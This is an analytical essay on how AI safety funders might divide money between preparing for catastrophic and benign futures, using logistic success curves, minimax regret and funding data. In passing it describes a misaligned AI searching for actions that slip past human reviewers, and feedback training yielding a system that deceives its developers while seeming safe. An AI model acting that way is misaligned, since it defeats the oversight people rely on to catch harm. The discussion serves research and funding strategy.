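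The premise fits research agendas somewhat better. DeepMind's researchers recognise that advanced AI may arrive late but design their main programme for an early arrival, while Anthropic's portfolio explicitly allows for the possibility that alignment is easy. Company safety policies do not fit the premise, because they depend on what AI systems can do rather than on a chosen set of futures.

These documents are all public, so their writers have reason to show that they considered a broad range of futures. Foundations and companies make most of their spending decisions in private, often with less time and fewer staff. Two-case planning could be more common in those decisions, but nobody appears to have checked.

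## Why do AI safety researchers concentrate on bad worlds?

Many AI safety researchers put the chance of catastrophe well below 50% but work mainly on futures in which alignment turns out to be hard, because they think their work does the most good there. They could be right even if those futures are improbable, just as engineers can be right to design tall buildings to survive earthquakes that will probably never happen.

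Worst-case thinking is most clearly useful against an intelligent opponent. Suppose people review the actions an AI system proposes, and one in a million possible actions would do great harm that the reviewers would miss. A system that chose at random would almost never pick such an action, whereas a misaligned system looking for a way past the reviewers might find one on the first day, so they should plan as though it will. But most of a funder's uncertainty doesn't involve an opponent. The training process isn't searching for dangerous systems, so what matters is how often it produces them. No one is setting the pace of AI progress to defeat the funder's plans, either. Funders therefore need some other reason to concentrate on bad worlds.

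### Where extra effort changes the outcome

One such reason comes from the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* explains it through an invented conversation. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, many of whose researchers are pessimistic about alignment.) An investor asks a security expert to advise a start-up whose drones will buy and sell goods by themselves. The expert puts the odds against their being secure at a million to one, because the head of the company isn't worried about people cheating the drones. Good advice might improve the odds fivefold, to 200,000 to one, but the chance of success would still be practically zero. If the chance had been 15%, she says, it could have made sense to look for ways of raising it to 30% or even 80%.

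The same reasoning applies to alignment. Let *x* be the progress researchers have made, *d* the difficulty of the problem on the same scale, and *p* the chance of avoiding catastrophe:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*x* − *d*))).

The slope of this curve, *p*(1 − *p*), measures how much a little extra progress is worth. It is 0.25 at even odds but only 0.0099 when the chance is 1% or 99%, so extra work does about 25 times as much good at even odds.

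| Chance of success at first | Value of a little extra progress, *p*(1 − *p*) | Chance after the odds improve fivefold | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.000001 | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 0.13 | 47% | 32 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 83% | 33 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 99.8% | 0.8 |

The last column shows that large improvements favour hard worlds somewhat more than small improvements do. A project that improved the odds fivefold would raise the chance nearly five times as much if it started at 1% as if it started at 99%, and would raise it most if it started at about 31%.

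Whether this argument favors working on bad worlds depends on what people expect, although they often treat it as a reason to do so. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist agree that there are three possible worlds and disagree only about how likely each one is.

| World | Chance of success | Optimist's probability | Pessimist's probability | Optimist's share of the value of extra work | Pessimist's share of the value of extra work |
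|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 80% | 5% | 17% | 1% |
| Middling | 50% | 15% | 15% | 82% | 82% |
| Hard | 1% | 5% | 80% | 1% | 17% |

The optimist puts the overall chance of success at 87% and the pessimist puts it at 13%, yet both should work mainly on the middling world, where extra work matters most. By this argument, optimists have good reason to concentrate on a worse world than they expect, but pessimists should concentrate on a better one. A pessimist who plans only for the most likely and the worst cases will leave the middling world out.

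Pessimists who follow this advice risk relying on convenient but unlikely assumptions. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* urges people who think they are losing to keep looking for "outs", the remaining ways to win. Ladish, who wrote it, concedes that this could encourage them to assume "comfortable improbabilities", though he tells them not to. The logistic curve gives a rough test. Someone choosing between a world with a 50% chance of success and one with a 1% chance should work on the better one only if its probability is above about 4%. A single convenient assumption with a 20% chance of being true easily passes this test, but three such assumptions, if independent, have a joint probability of 0.8% and fail it.

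The curve also assumes that an extra year of work makes equal progress in every world, however many people already work on that world's problems. If most researchers already work on the middling world, a newcomer may do more good elsewhere. Extra progress is worth only 2.8 times as much at 50% as at 10% or 90%, so moderate crowding could reverse the ranking. Much of what researchers build, such as skills and organisations, would be useful in several worlds.

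### Which worlds can people affect?

*Senses of Alignment By Default* reaches a similar conclusion without the curve. It calls the scenarios where human choices make the most difference "affectable worlds", and describes five views of alignment. On the three most optimistic views, AI systems turn out well because intelligence brings good behaviour, because companies don't want to harm their customers, or because commercial pressure, ordinary regulation and ordinary concern among staff are enough together. If any of these views is right, special effort adds little. On the most pessimistic view, only restricting or halting the development of advanced AI would help, and that would require international coordination that is very hard to achieve. On the remaining view, alignment is "tractable", meaning that AI systems don't turn out well by default but a determined effort can succeed. The essay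 gives this view a probability slightly below 50% but still recommends building most of a portfolio around it.

LessWrong automatically rejected the essay under its ban on AI-written text, so it is poor evidence of what researchers believe. The essay's argument is reasonable, but partly true by definition. If a tractable world is one in which special effort is necessary and sufficient, special effort will necessarily matter most there. A funder still has to work out which projects would make the difference and how likely that world is.

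The ranking also covers only misalignment. The essay acknowledges that even if alignment required no effort, people could still affect how others misuse AI and who benefits from it. The logistic curve has the same limitation, because it measures only whether humanity avoids catastrophe, not how good the outcome is.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) measures the value of work against an AI takeover as the amount it lowers the risk, multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. If powerful AI arrives soon, the rush could make that future worse, for example by letting a few people seize power. This possibility counts against the argument, often made, that AI safety work matters most if powerful AI arrives soon because the risk is then higher and fewer people will have worked on it.

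Two Forethought researchers made separate estimates for worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Both rated the future as most valuable in the 2035 world, about 30% to 50% more valuable than in the 2027 world. Cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world. They rated the 2045 world lower than the 2035 world, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. By their estimates, later automation is therefore not always better, even though it leaves more time for safety research.

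These figures are little more than guesses. The two researchers' absolute estimates differ by a factor of three to five, and they say that repeating the exercise on another day could easily have changed which world ranked highest. Their advice for different kinds of people depends less on the figures. Researchers who can start immediately may do most good by preparing for AI to arrive early, while funders may do more in worlds where it arrives closer to 2035, because new organisations and researchers take years to put money to use. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, a major source of AI safety funding, at 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources two to six times. A foundation that expects AI by 2027 would therefore have reason to prepare for a later date too, apart from any projects that would improve the future after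 catastrophe had been avoided.

### No second try

Scientists usually learn from failed attempts. *AGI Ruin* argues that AI safety can't rely on this, because alignment has to work "on the first critical try". A method that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, but only a 50% chance if the first failure is final.

This is a strong reason to give catastrophe extra weight. In the foundation's example, minimax regret switches from Mixed to Fortify once the worst future matters about 5.7 times as much, and human extinction could easily deserve a higher multiple. But a permanent loss makes a grant more valuable only if the grant would help prevent it.

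How many tries people get also depends on the world they are in. A try is critical when the system is powerful enough for a failure to be permanent. If AI improves gradually, developers will see many failures in weaker systems first, and can learn from them as long as the lessons still apply to stronger ones. Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on a similar assumption, that capabilities will not suddenly jump. Pessimists expect the most capable systems to behave in ways that developers could not have studied in weaker ones. This disagreement is about how AI will develop, so the irreversibility of extinction doesn't settle it.

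Opportunities can also disappear permanently. If several governments were willing to sign an AI treaty only during a two-year period, and nobody had worked out how to verify compliance in time, they might never get another chance. Losing the treaty would usually be far less serious than extinction, but just as irreversible. Irreversibility is therefore not unique to bad worlds, and a funder who cites it has to compare the sizes of the losses.

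### Does preparing for hard cases cover the easy ones?

Cryptographers usually assume that an eavesdropper can read every message. They don't believe this is always true, but a method that keeps messages private under that assumption will also work when nobody is listening. Alignment researchers reason the same way when they look for methods that would work without international cooperation, or without tools for inspecting an AI system's internal workings. Sarma and colleagues extend this reasoning to policy. In their view, planning for harder scenarios often helps in easier ones.

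A simple mathematical reason to concentrate on bad worlds is that a strategy's average result can't be lower than its worst one, so a strategy that is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average. It may even do much better than its worst case. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center, which looks for mathematical ways to understand neural networks, expects its methods to perform substantially better in practice than the worst-case limits it can prove.

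But an acceptable result can still be far from the best one available. Fortify is worth at least 40 in every future, but it has a regret of 40 in the benign one. Preparing for the worst case secures a minimum result for the foundation without showing how much better it could have done.

Whether preparation carries over also depends on the kind of preparation. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* ranks possible worlds by what it would take to align AI powerful enough to transform society.

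| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sensible goals and instructions |
| 2–3 | Careful training on human feedback, with AI-generated feedback added at level 3 |
| 4–5 | Methods for supervising work too difficult for people to check unaided, with AI systems helping to improve the methods at level 5 |
| 6 | Supervision that also inspects a system's internal workings for signs of deception |
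| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain |
| 8–9 | A theory of how systems will behave before anyone builds them, or an alternative to deep learning, the current way of building AI |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

The scale's levels are ordered but not evenly spaced, with especially large jumps after levels 5 and 7. The techniques build on one another, so methods developed for level 6 should generally also work at level 3. This supports developing alignment techniques for hard worlds.

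The argument for concentrating on bad worlds does not extend to a whole AI safety budget. The danger of people misusing an aligned system doesn't depend on how hard it was to align, so misuse accounts for more of the remaining danger when alignment is easy. A tool that detects deception by an AI system, for example, won't stop a criminal from misusing a system that isn't deceptive. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* therefore recommends moving resources in easy worlds towards misuse, economic effects and relations between countries.

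Some strategies are even harmful in the wrong world. Training on human feedback would solve the problem at level 2, but at level 6 it could produce a system that seems safe while deceiving its developers. The essay warns that methods essential to success in an easy world could lead to catastrophe in a hard one. This is a good reason to be careful with easy-world alignment methods, but it doesn't apply to most other projects for easy worlds, such as retraining workers. Conversely, *Senses of Alignment By Default* warns that policies designed for a world where alignment is practically impossible could do harm in one where it is achievable. For example, a long halt to AI development might prevent the experiments that would have solved the problem.

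Worst-case assumptions can also make a problem unsolvable. In machine learning, a method that assumes nothing about its data has no basis for predicting new cases, so researchers have to choose what to assume the worst about. Requiring an alignment method to withstand every conceivable failure might rule out every method, including some that would have worked in the real world. Cryptographers avoid this by assuming the worst only about the eavesdropper.

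Worst-case analysis is still possible if researchers set a more modest goal. When an opponent picks the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, a forecaster can't count on being right more than half the time. But some methods guarantee low regret, meaning that over a long series the forecaster will do nearly as well as the best of a given group of advisers.

### Spreading researchers across the levels

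Since nobody knows which level is correct, researchers could divide themselves among the levels in proportion to how likely each one is. This division is best if work at one level doesn't help at the others, each doubling of effort at a level adds the same benefit, and that benefit is equal across levels. If the benefit of a doubling differs between levels, each level's share should be proportional to its probability multiplied by that benefit. With the optimist's probabilities from the earlier table, dividing by probability alone would put 80% of researchers on the easy world. If a doubling brought 25 times as much benefit in the middling world as in either of the others, the easy world would get 17% and the middling world 82%.

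*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* describes a rule, suggested by Chris Olah of Anthropic, that doesn't require probabilities. Under this rule, researchers should support any method that goes beyond current practice, would otherwise go undeveloped, and would reduce the risk in at least some scenarios. When GPT-4 was a leading model, the essay placed the methods in use between levels 2 and 3, so the rule would have favoured work from about level 4 upwards. The rule would steadily move the field towards harder scenarios, even if nobody believed the hardest one was true. The essay leaves open whether the rule is right, since a method that turns out to be insufficient may hide problems instead of solving them. The rule also covers only alignment methods, so it doesn't help decide how much money should go to anything else.

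### Are the costs as lopsided as they seem?

Another common argument, set out by Sarma and colleagues, is that preparing too little for powerful AI would do far more harm than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and governments weren't ready, developers might release dangerous systems without safeguards, and countries with better strategies might pull ahead. Everyone would see that the failure to prepare was to blame. If it didn't arrive until 2050, the apparent downside would be that governments had trained experts and built systems for testing and monitoring AI earlier than necessary, but the experts and systems would still be useful.

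They also present the case against concentrating on bad worlds. Money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present problems or for beneficial uses of AI. Badly designed rules could favour large companies, discourage research, hold back open-source developers and prevent people from using AI to defend themselves against attacks. These losses are spread over many people and years, so planners easily underestimate them.

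Their other objection is that the argument can justify almost any amount of spending on precaution. Suppose the foundation values avoiding catastrophe at $10 trillion. A $1 million grant then pays for itself if it lowers the risk by one in ten million. That change is far too small to measure, so almost any applicant could claim to achieve it. Because the foundation's budget is fixed, it should compare each grant with the best other use of the money, as regret does, rather than with doing nothing.

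The asymmetry could still be real, and if it were large enough, leaving out good futures would barely change how much effort a planner should make. Climate researchers have calculated a ratio between the costs of emitting too much and too little, but Sarma and colleagues offer no such ratio for AI, and they say some of the losses from excessive caution cannot be counted.

The balance probably also differs between kinds of spending. Testing AI systems for dangerous abilities is fairly cheap and is useful whenever powerful AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues accept the asymmetry there and advise governments to base security policy on the shorter of the plausible timelines. Strict limits on what developers may release could cost much more than testing if the danger turned out to be small.

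Their general preference for actions that are useful across many scenarios works well for testing and technical expertise. But a funder who applied it to every grant would reject projects that help in only one kind of future, whether that future is good or bad.

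## Which AI policies and projects pay off mainly in benign worlds?

Some AI projects would be worth much more if alignment turned out to be easy, if AI arrived slowly, or if governments handled it competently. The table sorts nine of them by the kind of benign world where they would probably do the most good. The last column lists what each might still achieve in a bad world. These are judgements, because nobody has measured the returns.

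| Project | Does most good if | Value in a bad world |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the economic gains from AI | Alignment is easy | None after extinction, but some if the danger is unrest |
| Tools for public reasoning | Alignment is easy | Earlier warnings, if people can trust the tools |
| Research on what a good long-run outcome requires | Alignment is easy | Perhaps a better result from AI that escapes control |
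| Training researchers | AI arrives slowly | High if alignment is hard, low if AI arrives before they finish |
| Building institutions | AI arrives slowly | High if they are ready in time |
| Retraining workers | AI arrives slowly | Low |
| Technical standards | Institutions are competent | Low if nobody enforces them |
| International forums | Institutions are competent | Useful contacts in a crisis |
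| Resilience | Institutions are competent | High |

jackva, in *jackva’s quick takes*, objected to a forum debate about whether to work on humanity's survival or on the quality of its future, partly because few projects differ predictably in which of the two they serve. That is true of resilience and of training researchers, which could be as useful in a bad world as in a good one. It is less true of retraining workers or sharing the gains from AI.

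### If alignment is easy

If AI does most of the work, most of the income may go to the people who own the systems. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026) expects any massive economic disruption from AI to bring enough growth to pay for a much larger safety net. He thinks governments will design better policies if they start before a public backlash.

Plans to share the gains from AI would be worthless if AI killed everyone. But if AI turns out badly, Barak guesses that the cause will be a "hot mess" of job losses, inequality, distrust and smaller accidents. Sharing the gains would make that less likely.

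Tools for public reasoning would help people check claims and see what their governments are doing. Barak wants journalists, citizens and oversight bodies to have AI strong enough to find evidence of wrongdoing in huge numbers of documents. The same tools could help people notice that alignment was failing, unless the tools were misaligned too.

Research on good long-run outcomes covers which values to give AI systems, whether those systems deserve rights, and who should control resources in space. The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-authors argue for this research in the essay series *Better Futures*. A supplement to the series, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), suggests that it could be useful even if alignment failed. Developers might be able to choose goals for a superintelligence that would lead to a good future even if it took power from humans.

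### Is there more to gain from survival or from flourishing?

In the supplement's argument, the expected value of the future is roughly the product of two numbers, *S* × *F*. Surviving, *S*, is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing, *F*, is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

Suppose *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%. Adding one percentage point to *F* raises their product by 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. Adding one to *S* raises it by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, an eighth as much. Forethought prefers to compare the gains from reducing each shortfall by 1%. *F* is 90 points short of 100% and *S* is 20 points short, so the gain is 0.8 × 0.009 = 0.0072 for *F* and 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0002 for *S*, a ratio of 36. The other three rows of the table cover the range of estimates that Forethought considers reasonable.

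| *S* | *F* | Gain from *F* relative to *S*, one percentage point each | Gain from *F* relative to *S*, 1% of each shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

These ratios are correct, although the published gains behind the 9,801 are both a hundred times too large.

In general, the ratios are *S*/*F* and *S*(1 − *F*) / (*F*(1 − *S*)). Both are above 1 when *S* is higher than *F* and below 1 when *S* is lower. For someone who puts survival at 10% and flourishing at 50%, survival offers five times as much to gain by the first measure and nine times as much by the second. The argument therefore works only for people who are more optimistic about avoiding catastrophe than about what comes afterwards.

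It also depends on a very high standard for the best future. Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays, acknowledges in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026) that a world far better than today's could still achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. Someone who thought a free, healthy and prosperous world was already close to the best would put *F* much higher, and might see more to gain from survival.

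Forethought adds that preventing a catastrophe may be worth less than it seems, because a world that comes close to one is probably badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an *F* of 19%, while a badly run world has a 38% risk and an *F* of 1%. The average *F* is 10%. But if somebody's work prevented a catastrophe, there is a 38/(38 + 2) = 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the expected *F* of the world they saved is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%.

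*The case for trying to make good futures better*, a post by a Forethought employee, uses a simpler model. It assumes a 10% chance of extinction and, if humanity survives, a 10% chance of a near-best future, with all other futures worth 1% as much. Removing the risk of extinction would then be worth about as much as raising the chance of a near-best future by 1.2 percentage points. (The post gives 1.9, which seems to be a slip.)

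### Can anyone improve the long-run future?

A large possible gain justifies spending money only if the money can achieve some of it. Forethought concedes that if its case fails, it probably fails on this point. One company can fund alignment research alone, but rules on AI rights or on resources in space need agreement among governments. People will also pay a lot to avoid being killed, but few care how others will use distant galaxies.

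Forethought's rough guesses are that flourishing offers about 100 times as much to gain as survival, is 10 to 100 times more neglected, and is 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. If the last two cancel out, as Forethought suggests, flourishing would be about 100 times more important, but Forethought concludes only that it is "at least in the same ballpark of priority" as survival. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures*, a forum critique, argues that MacAskill understates what his reasoning implies. The caution seems wise to me because all three numbers are guesses.

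The critique's more serious objection is that nobody can predict whether an action will make the distant future better or worse. A treaty on space signed now could prevent a better one that advanced AI might later help write. The critique also faults the essays for leaving out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one that spreads suffering across many planets. If such futures are likely, increasing humanity's power could do harm. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill left them out to keep the argument focused, and that they didn't think such futures were very unlikely or safe to ignore.

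Forethought also says this research looks better if AGI is at least three years away, because new fields take years to produce results. Its value therefore depends on AGI arriving late enough, and on either alignment being easy or people having some influence over what a misaligned AI would do.

### If AI arrives slowly

A student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2027 will finish too late to help if AGI arrives in 2029. New regulators also need years to hire experts and earn trust. But both could be extremely valuable if AGI arrives late and alignment is hard, so their value depends more on having enough time than on things going well.

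Retraining pays off only if the new job lasts long enough to recover the cost. Suppose a course costs $20,000 and raises a worker's pay by $5,000 a year. The worker recovers the full cost after four years in the new job, but only a quarter of it if AI takes over that job after one year.

The value of retraining depends on when employers adopt AI, which may be long after developers build it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), and expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around it. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, retraining could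 be worthwhile even if very capable AI arrives soon.

### If institutions are competent

Technical standards, such as agreed ways to test a system or report an accident, do the most good when regulators or customers insist on them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a 2000 US law helped online business grow by making electronic signatures legally valid. But they warn that rules written too early can lock in categories that stop making sense as the technology changes.

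International forums depend even more on government cooperation. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from around the world, and the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants to the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. If governments refuse to cooperate, these meetings won't lead to a treaty, though the scientists would still know whom to contact in an emergency.

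Resilience is the capacity to deal with harm when it happens. It takes competent institutions to build, but it pays off when something goes wrong, so it is only partly a benign-world investment. Narayanan and Kapoor make it the centre of their policy advice and divide it into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building capacity, for example by hiring technical experts in government and requiring developers to be more open
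- direct defences that help whatever AI turns out to be like, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers
- spreading AI and power over it more widely, through competition, open models and several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies because they would help in any future. Governments could still regret them, since another use of the money might have done more good. The fourth group, however, is a bet on a benign world. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these policies could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

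People who expect far more dramatic change can also support much of this. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the premise that AI is a normal technology but says the policy conclusions drawn from it may be correct, since defences need to keep up with attackers. Jackson's RAND perspective, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), also puts resilience at the core of national AI strategy.

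### When safety measures do harm

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, or limiting how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI through measures such as licences for developers, export controls and bans on open-weight models. If a superintelligence might escape control, it makes sense to have only a few developers for governments to watch. But if AI is an ordinary technology, the main dangers come from how people use it, and these limits could make those dangers worse.

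Fewer developers would mean less competition and more concentrated wealth. Many products would rely on the same model, so a single flaw could expose all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers could study the most advanced systems. A government that relied on keeping AI scarce might neglect other defences, and would be badly exposed if somebody stole or leaked a model.

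*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that restrictions can buy a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind the best ones. It compares these restrictions with past American limits on encryption software, which officials feared would help criminals. Courts and later administrations removed those limits, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Keeping the limits would have done enormous harm that would have been hard to see in advance.

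This is a good argument against relying only on restrictions. It is a weaker argument against using restrictions to gain time, since a few months could matter a great deal if hospitals and power companies used them to repair their software. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run. They think governments neglect resilience partly because it requires many agencies to work together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

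Barak has a related worry that applies even if alignment is easy. Measures that keep AI away from dangerous people may also concentrate it in a small group, which could use an obedient AI to take over a democracy. He is concerned about measures that reduce competition, reserve the best systems for a chosen few, or give more control to an AI that people believe to be good.

In one of his scenarios, terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and limits new models to the laboratories and national security. This safety measure prompts China to start a secret programme, each side fears the other, and one eventually strikes first.

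Barak accepts restrictions that address specific, measurable risks, and would keep a verified pause in AI development among the options. He also mentions a proposal for a pause with open research and wide access to AI, so slowing development need not concentrate power. Barak has ties to OpenAI, which sells access to its models, though he writes in a personal capacity. His preference for wide release rests on the assumption that developers will be able to detect AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals.

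### Are these options underfunded?

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the best recent source on who funds AI safety. Its totals for individual funders add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026, although some money is counted twice. The table shows five of the largest funders.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Stated priorities in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
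| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Catastrophic risks, including training and events |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Biological and cyber resilience, model safety, effects on young people |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between them |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | International cooperation, safety and governance capacity |
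| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly existential risk |

Nobody has classified this money by the kind of future in which it would be useful. Judging by the priorities, training, resilience and international cooperation seem to receive a fair amount. The OpenAI Foundation is developing a separate programme on AI's economic effects, which could cover retraining or sharing the gains.

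Research on good long-run outcomes seems to receive much less funding. Coefficient Giving's call for founders of new AI safety organisations automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Coefficient supports other causes through other programmes, but the filter could still bias which strategies people think of, because founders have little reason to develop ideas that the largest funder will not read. Forethought also expected Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, to decline to fund many kinds of better-futures work.

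Far more people appear to work on AI safety than on securing a near-best future. In 2025, roughly 1,100 people worked at organisations focused on AI safety, about 600 on technical research and 500 on policy and other work. *The case for trying to make good futures better* estimates that around ten people work specifically on securing a near-best future. Both figures are rough, and the estimate of ten excludes people who improve the long-run future while working on something else, such as democracy.

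A field's small budget and staff don't show that it is underfunded. That depends on whether the next million dollars would do more good there than in alignment research. Growiec and Prettner (2026) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that even a low risk of catastrophe justifies large spending on AI safety, and they call the present level alarmingly low. Safety and benign-world projects could therefore both be underfunded, in which case the extra money should come from outside AI safety.

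Their result depends on how good the best futures are. Their main model limits how much people can gain from growing richer, so even extraordinary abundance doesn't justify much risk of extinction. Without that limit, the benefits of AI can outweigh the risk, though society would still pay a great deal to reduce it. Forethought's low estimates of *F*, by contrast, assume that the best futures are vastly better than merely good ones.

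Another reply is that industry already pays for the benefits of AI. A reader commenting on a Forethought newsletter suggested that the people building AI were already working towards flourishing. Companies do have good reason to build products that customers will buy. But if a medical AI project were worth 100 and had a 90% chance of going ahead without charity, a grant that made it certain would add only 10 on average. The same kind of grant would add 36 if it went to a public project worth 40 that had only a 10% chance of going ahead without it.

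This reply is a reason not to fund most commercial uses of AI, but it applies to much less of the list at the start. A company earns little by retraining workers it no longer needs, protecting a small hospital that cannot pay, or sharing its profits with people who are not its customers. It may fund technical standards, but mainly ones that suit its own products. We cannot tell from the available figures whether benign-world options as a group are underfunded, because governments might pay for some of these projects and a proper comparison would have to include their budgets as well as those of foundations. The evidence of neglect is strongest for research on good long-run outcomes, which is also where funders know least about what their money would achieve.

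## What would a regret analysis of AI safety spending show?

To find out whether projects for benign worlds deserve more money, a funder would have to estimate how far each way of dividing a budget would fall short of the best division for each future. No published study appears to have done this for an AI safety budget, although several people have proposed it and a 2026 study did something similar for computing power.

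### Proposals and a test by judgement

Writers on AI safety forums have suggested using Robust Decision Making (RDM) for AI governance. One early proposal would start with an agent-based model, a simulation in which developers, regulators, companies and members of the public each follow their own rules and react to one another. Analysts would then design better policies for the scenarios in which existing policies do badly, and test the new policies in tens of thousands of other scenarios. The proposal outlines how this might work for existential risk but doesn't build the model. It would also design policies only for scenarios that go badly, a weakness that Eker and Kwakkel criticised in water planning.

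The 2026 LessWrong project proposal that warned against preparing for only a few likely scenarios says its author knew of nobody using exploratory modeling for AI governance. It recommends a shared model that think tanks could adapt to their own plans. This would be cheaper than building many models, but the proposal acknowledges that think tanks using the same one would tend to make the same mistakes. Mengesha recommends RDM for company safety policies but doesn't run a model either.

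The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, has tested actual policies, though it relied on judgement. For *AI Preparedness*, seven staff members independently assessed more than forty policies for Europe. They scored each policy's urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and judged how well it would work in CFG's five scenarios. They kept twenty, including common European rules for deploying AI, secure data centres and more research on AI safety.

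CFG describes in words how valuable each policy is in each scenario. Safety research, for example, is "critical" in an arms race and still "valuable" in a plateau, where it could make widely available models harder to misuse. Thirteen of the twenty policies receive one of the strongest descriptions ("critical", "essential", "most valuable" or "most urgent") for the arms race, but only four do for the plateau.

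Less may be at stake in a plateau. But the selection method would tend to produce the same pattern, because every policy had to be useful in several scenarios. This excluded any policy that was extremely valuable in a plateau but useless elsewhere. A regret calculation would at least have shown what Europe gave up by leaving such a policy out.

The test also doesn't compare what Europe would achieve by spending the same money on different policies. CFG says its scores are only indicative and don't account for how the policies affect one another. This gap is awkward because CFG also says that the twenty policies work as a system and that governments shouldn't pick and choose among them.

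### A regret calculation for computing power

AI companies divide their computing power among research that makes AI more capable, research that makes it safer, and services for customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) used minimax regret to choose a division before anyone knows how well safety research works.

Gan's model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements rather than measurements. The model's company starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. A regulator can change these shares, but customers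 may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and no advance may arrive more than a year late.

Gan tested 11,804 divisions under 13 assumptions about safety research. In some, the research is less productive than expected, or its results work less well on stronger systems. In others, it also makes AI more capable (a "spillover"). A division's regret is how much higher the probability of catastrophe is than under the best division for a regulator who knew which assumption was true. In the main version, minimax regret selects 50% for capability research, 14.5% for safety and 35.5% for customers. The table shows how this division does under five of the assumptions.

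| Assumption about safety research | Risk at full speed | Risk with the chosen division | Regret (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as expected | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0 |
| One and a half times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 0 |
| As expected, with spillover | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 |
| Benefits from growing computing power, with spillover | 59.2% | 36.2% | 5.9 |

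The chosen division has zero regret under all ten assumptions without spillover. The regulator reduces risk most by using the whole allowance, no matter how productive safety research is, and the allowance covers the same amount of computing power under each assumption. With spillover, safety research speeds up progress, so customers lose less and a regulator who knew this could devote more computing power to safety.

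Gan measures regret only in the probability of catastrophe and fixes the customers' sacrifice in advance, so asking too much of them can never cause regret. The 13 assumptions also leave the underlying danger unchanged, so none describes a world in which AI is much less dangerous to begin with. The analysis therefore doesn't establish that good and bad futures call for the same spending.

Gan does vary the danger in a separate calculation, which assumes that the regulator knows how safety research works and can concentrate it early in the period. If the risk at full speed is 75%, giving up 11.5% of services lowers it by 24 percentage points, to 51%. If the risk at full speed is 5%, the same sacrifice lowers it by only 2.4 points. A regulator might reasonably make the sacrifice in the first case and not in the second, but would first have to decide how much lost service a one-point reduction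 in risk is worth.

### An invented budget

A much simpler model can put both kinds of loss on one scale. Its numbers are invented. Suppose the foundation spends a share *x* of its budget on cutting the risk of catastrophe and the rest on improving the future if no catastrophe happens. Let *d* be the difficulty of the problem, from 0 to 1, measured as the chance of catastrophe if nobody spends anything on preventing it. Let *c* be the share of the future's value that is lost if nothing goes to improving outcomes. The value of the budget is then

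*V* = (1 − *d* + *dx*)(1 − *cx*).

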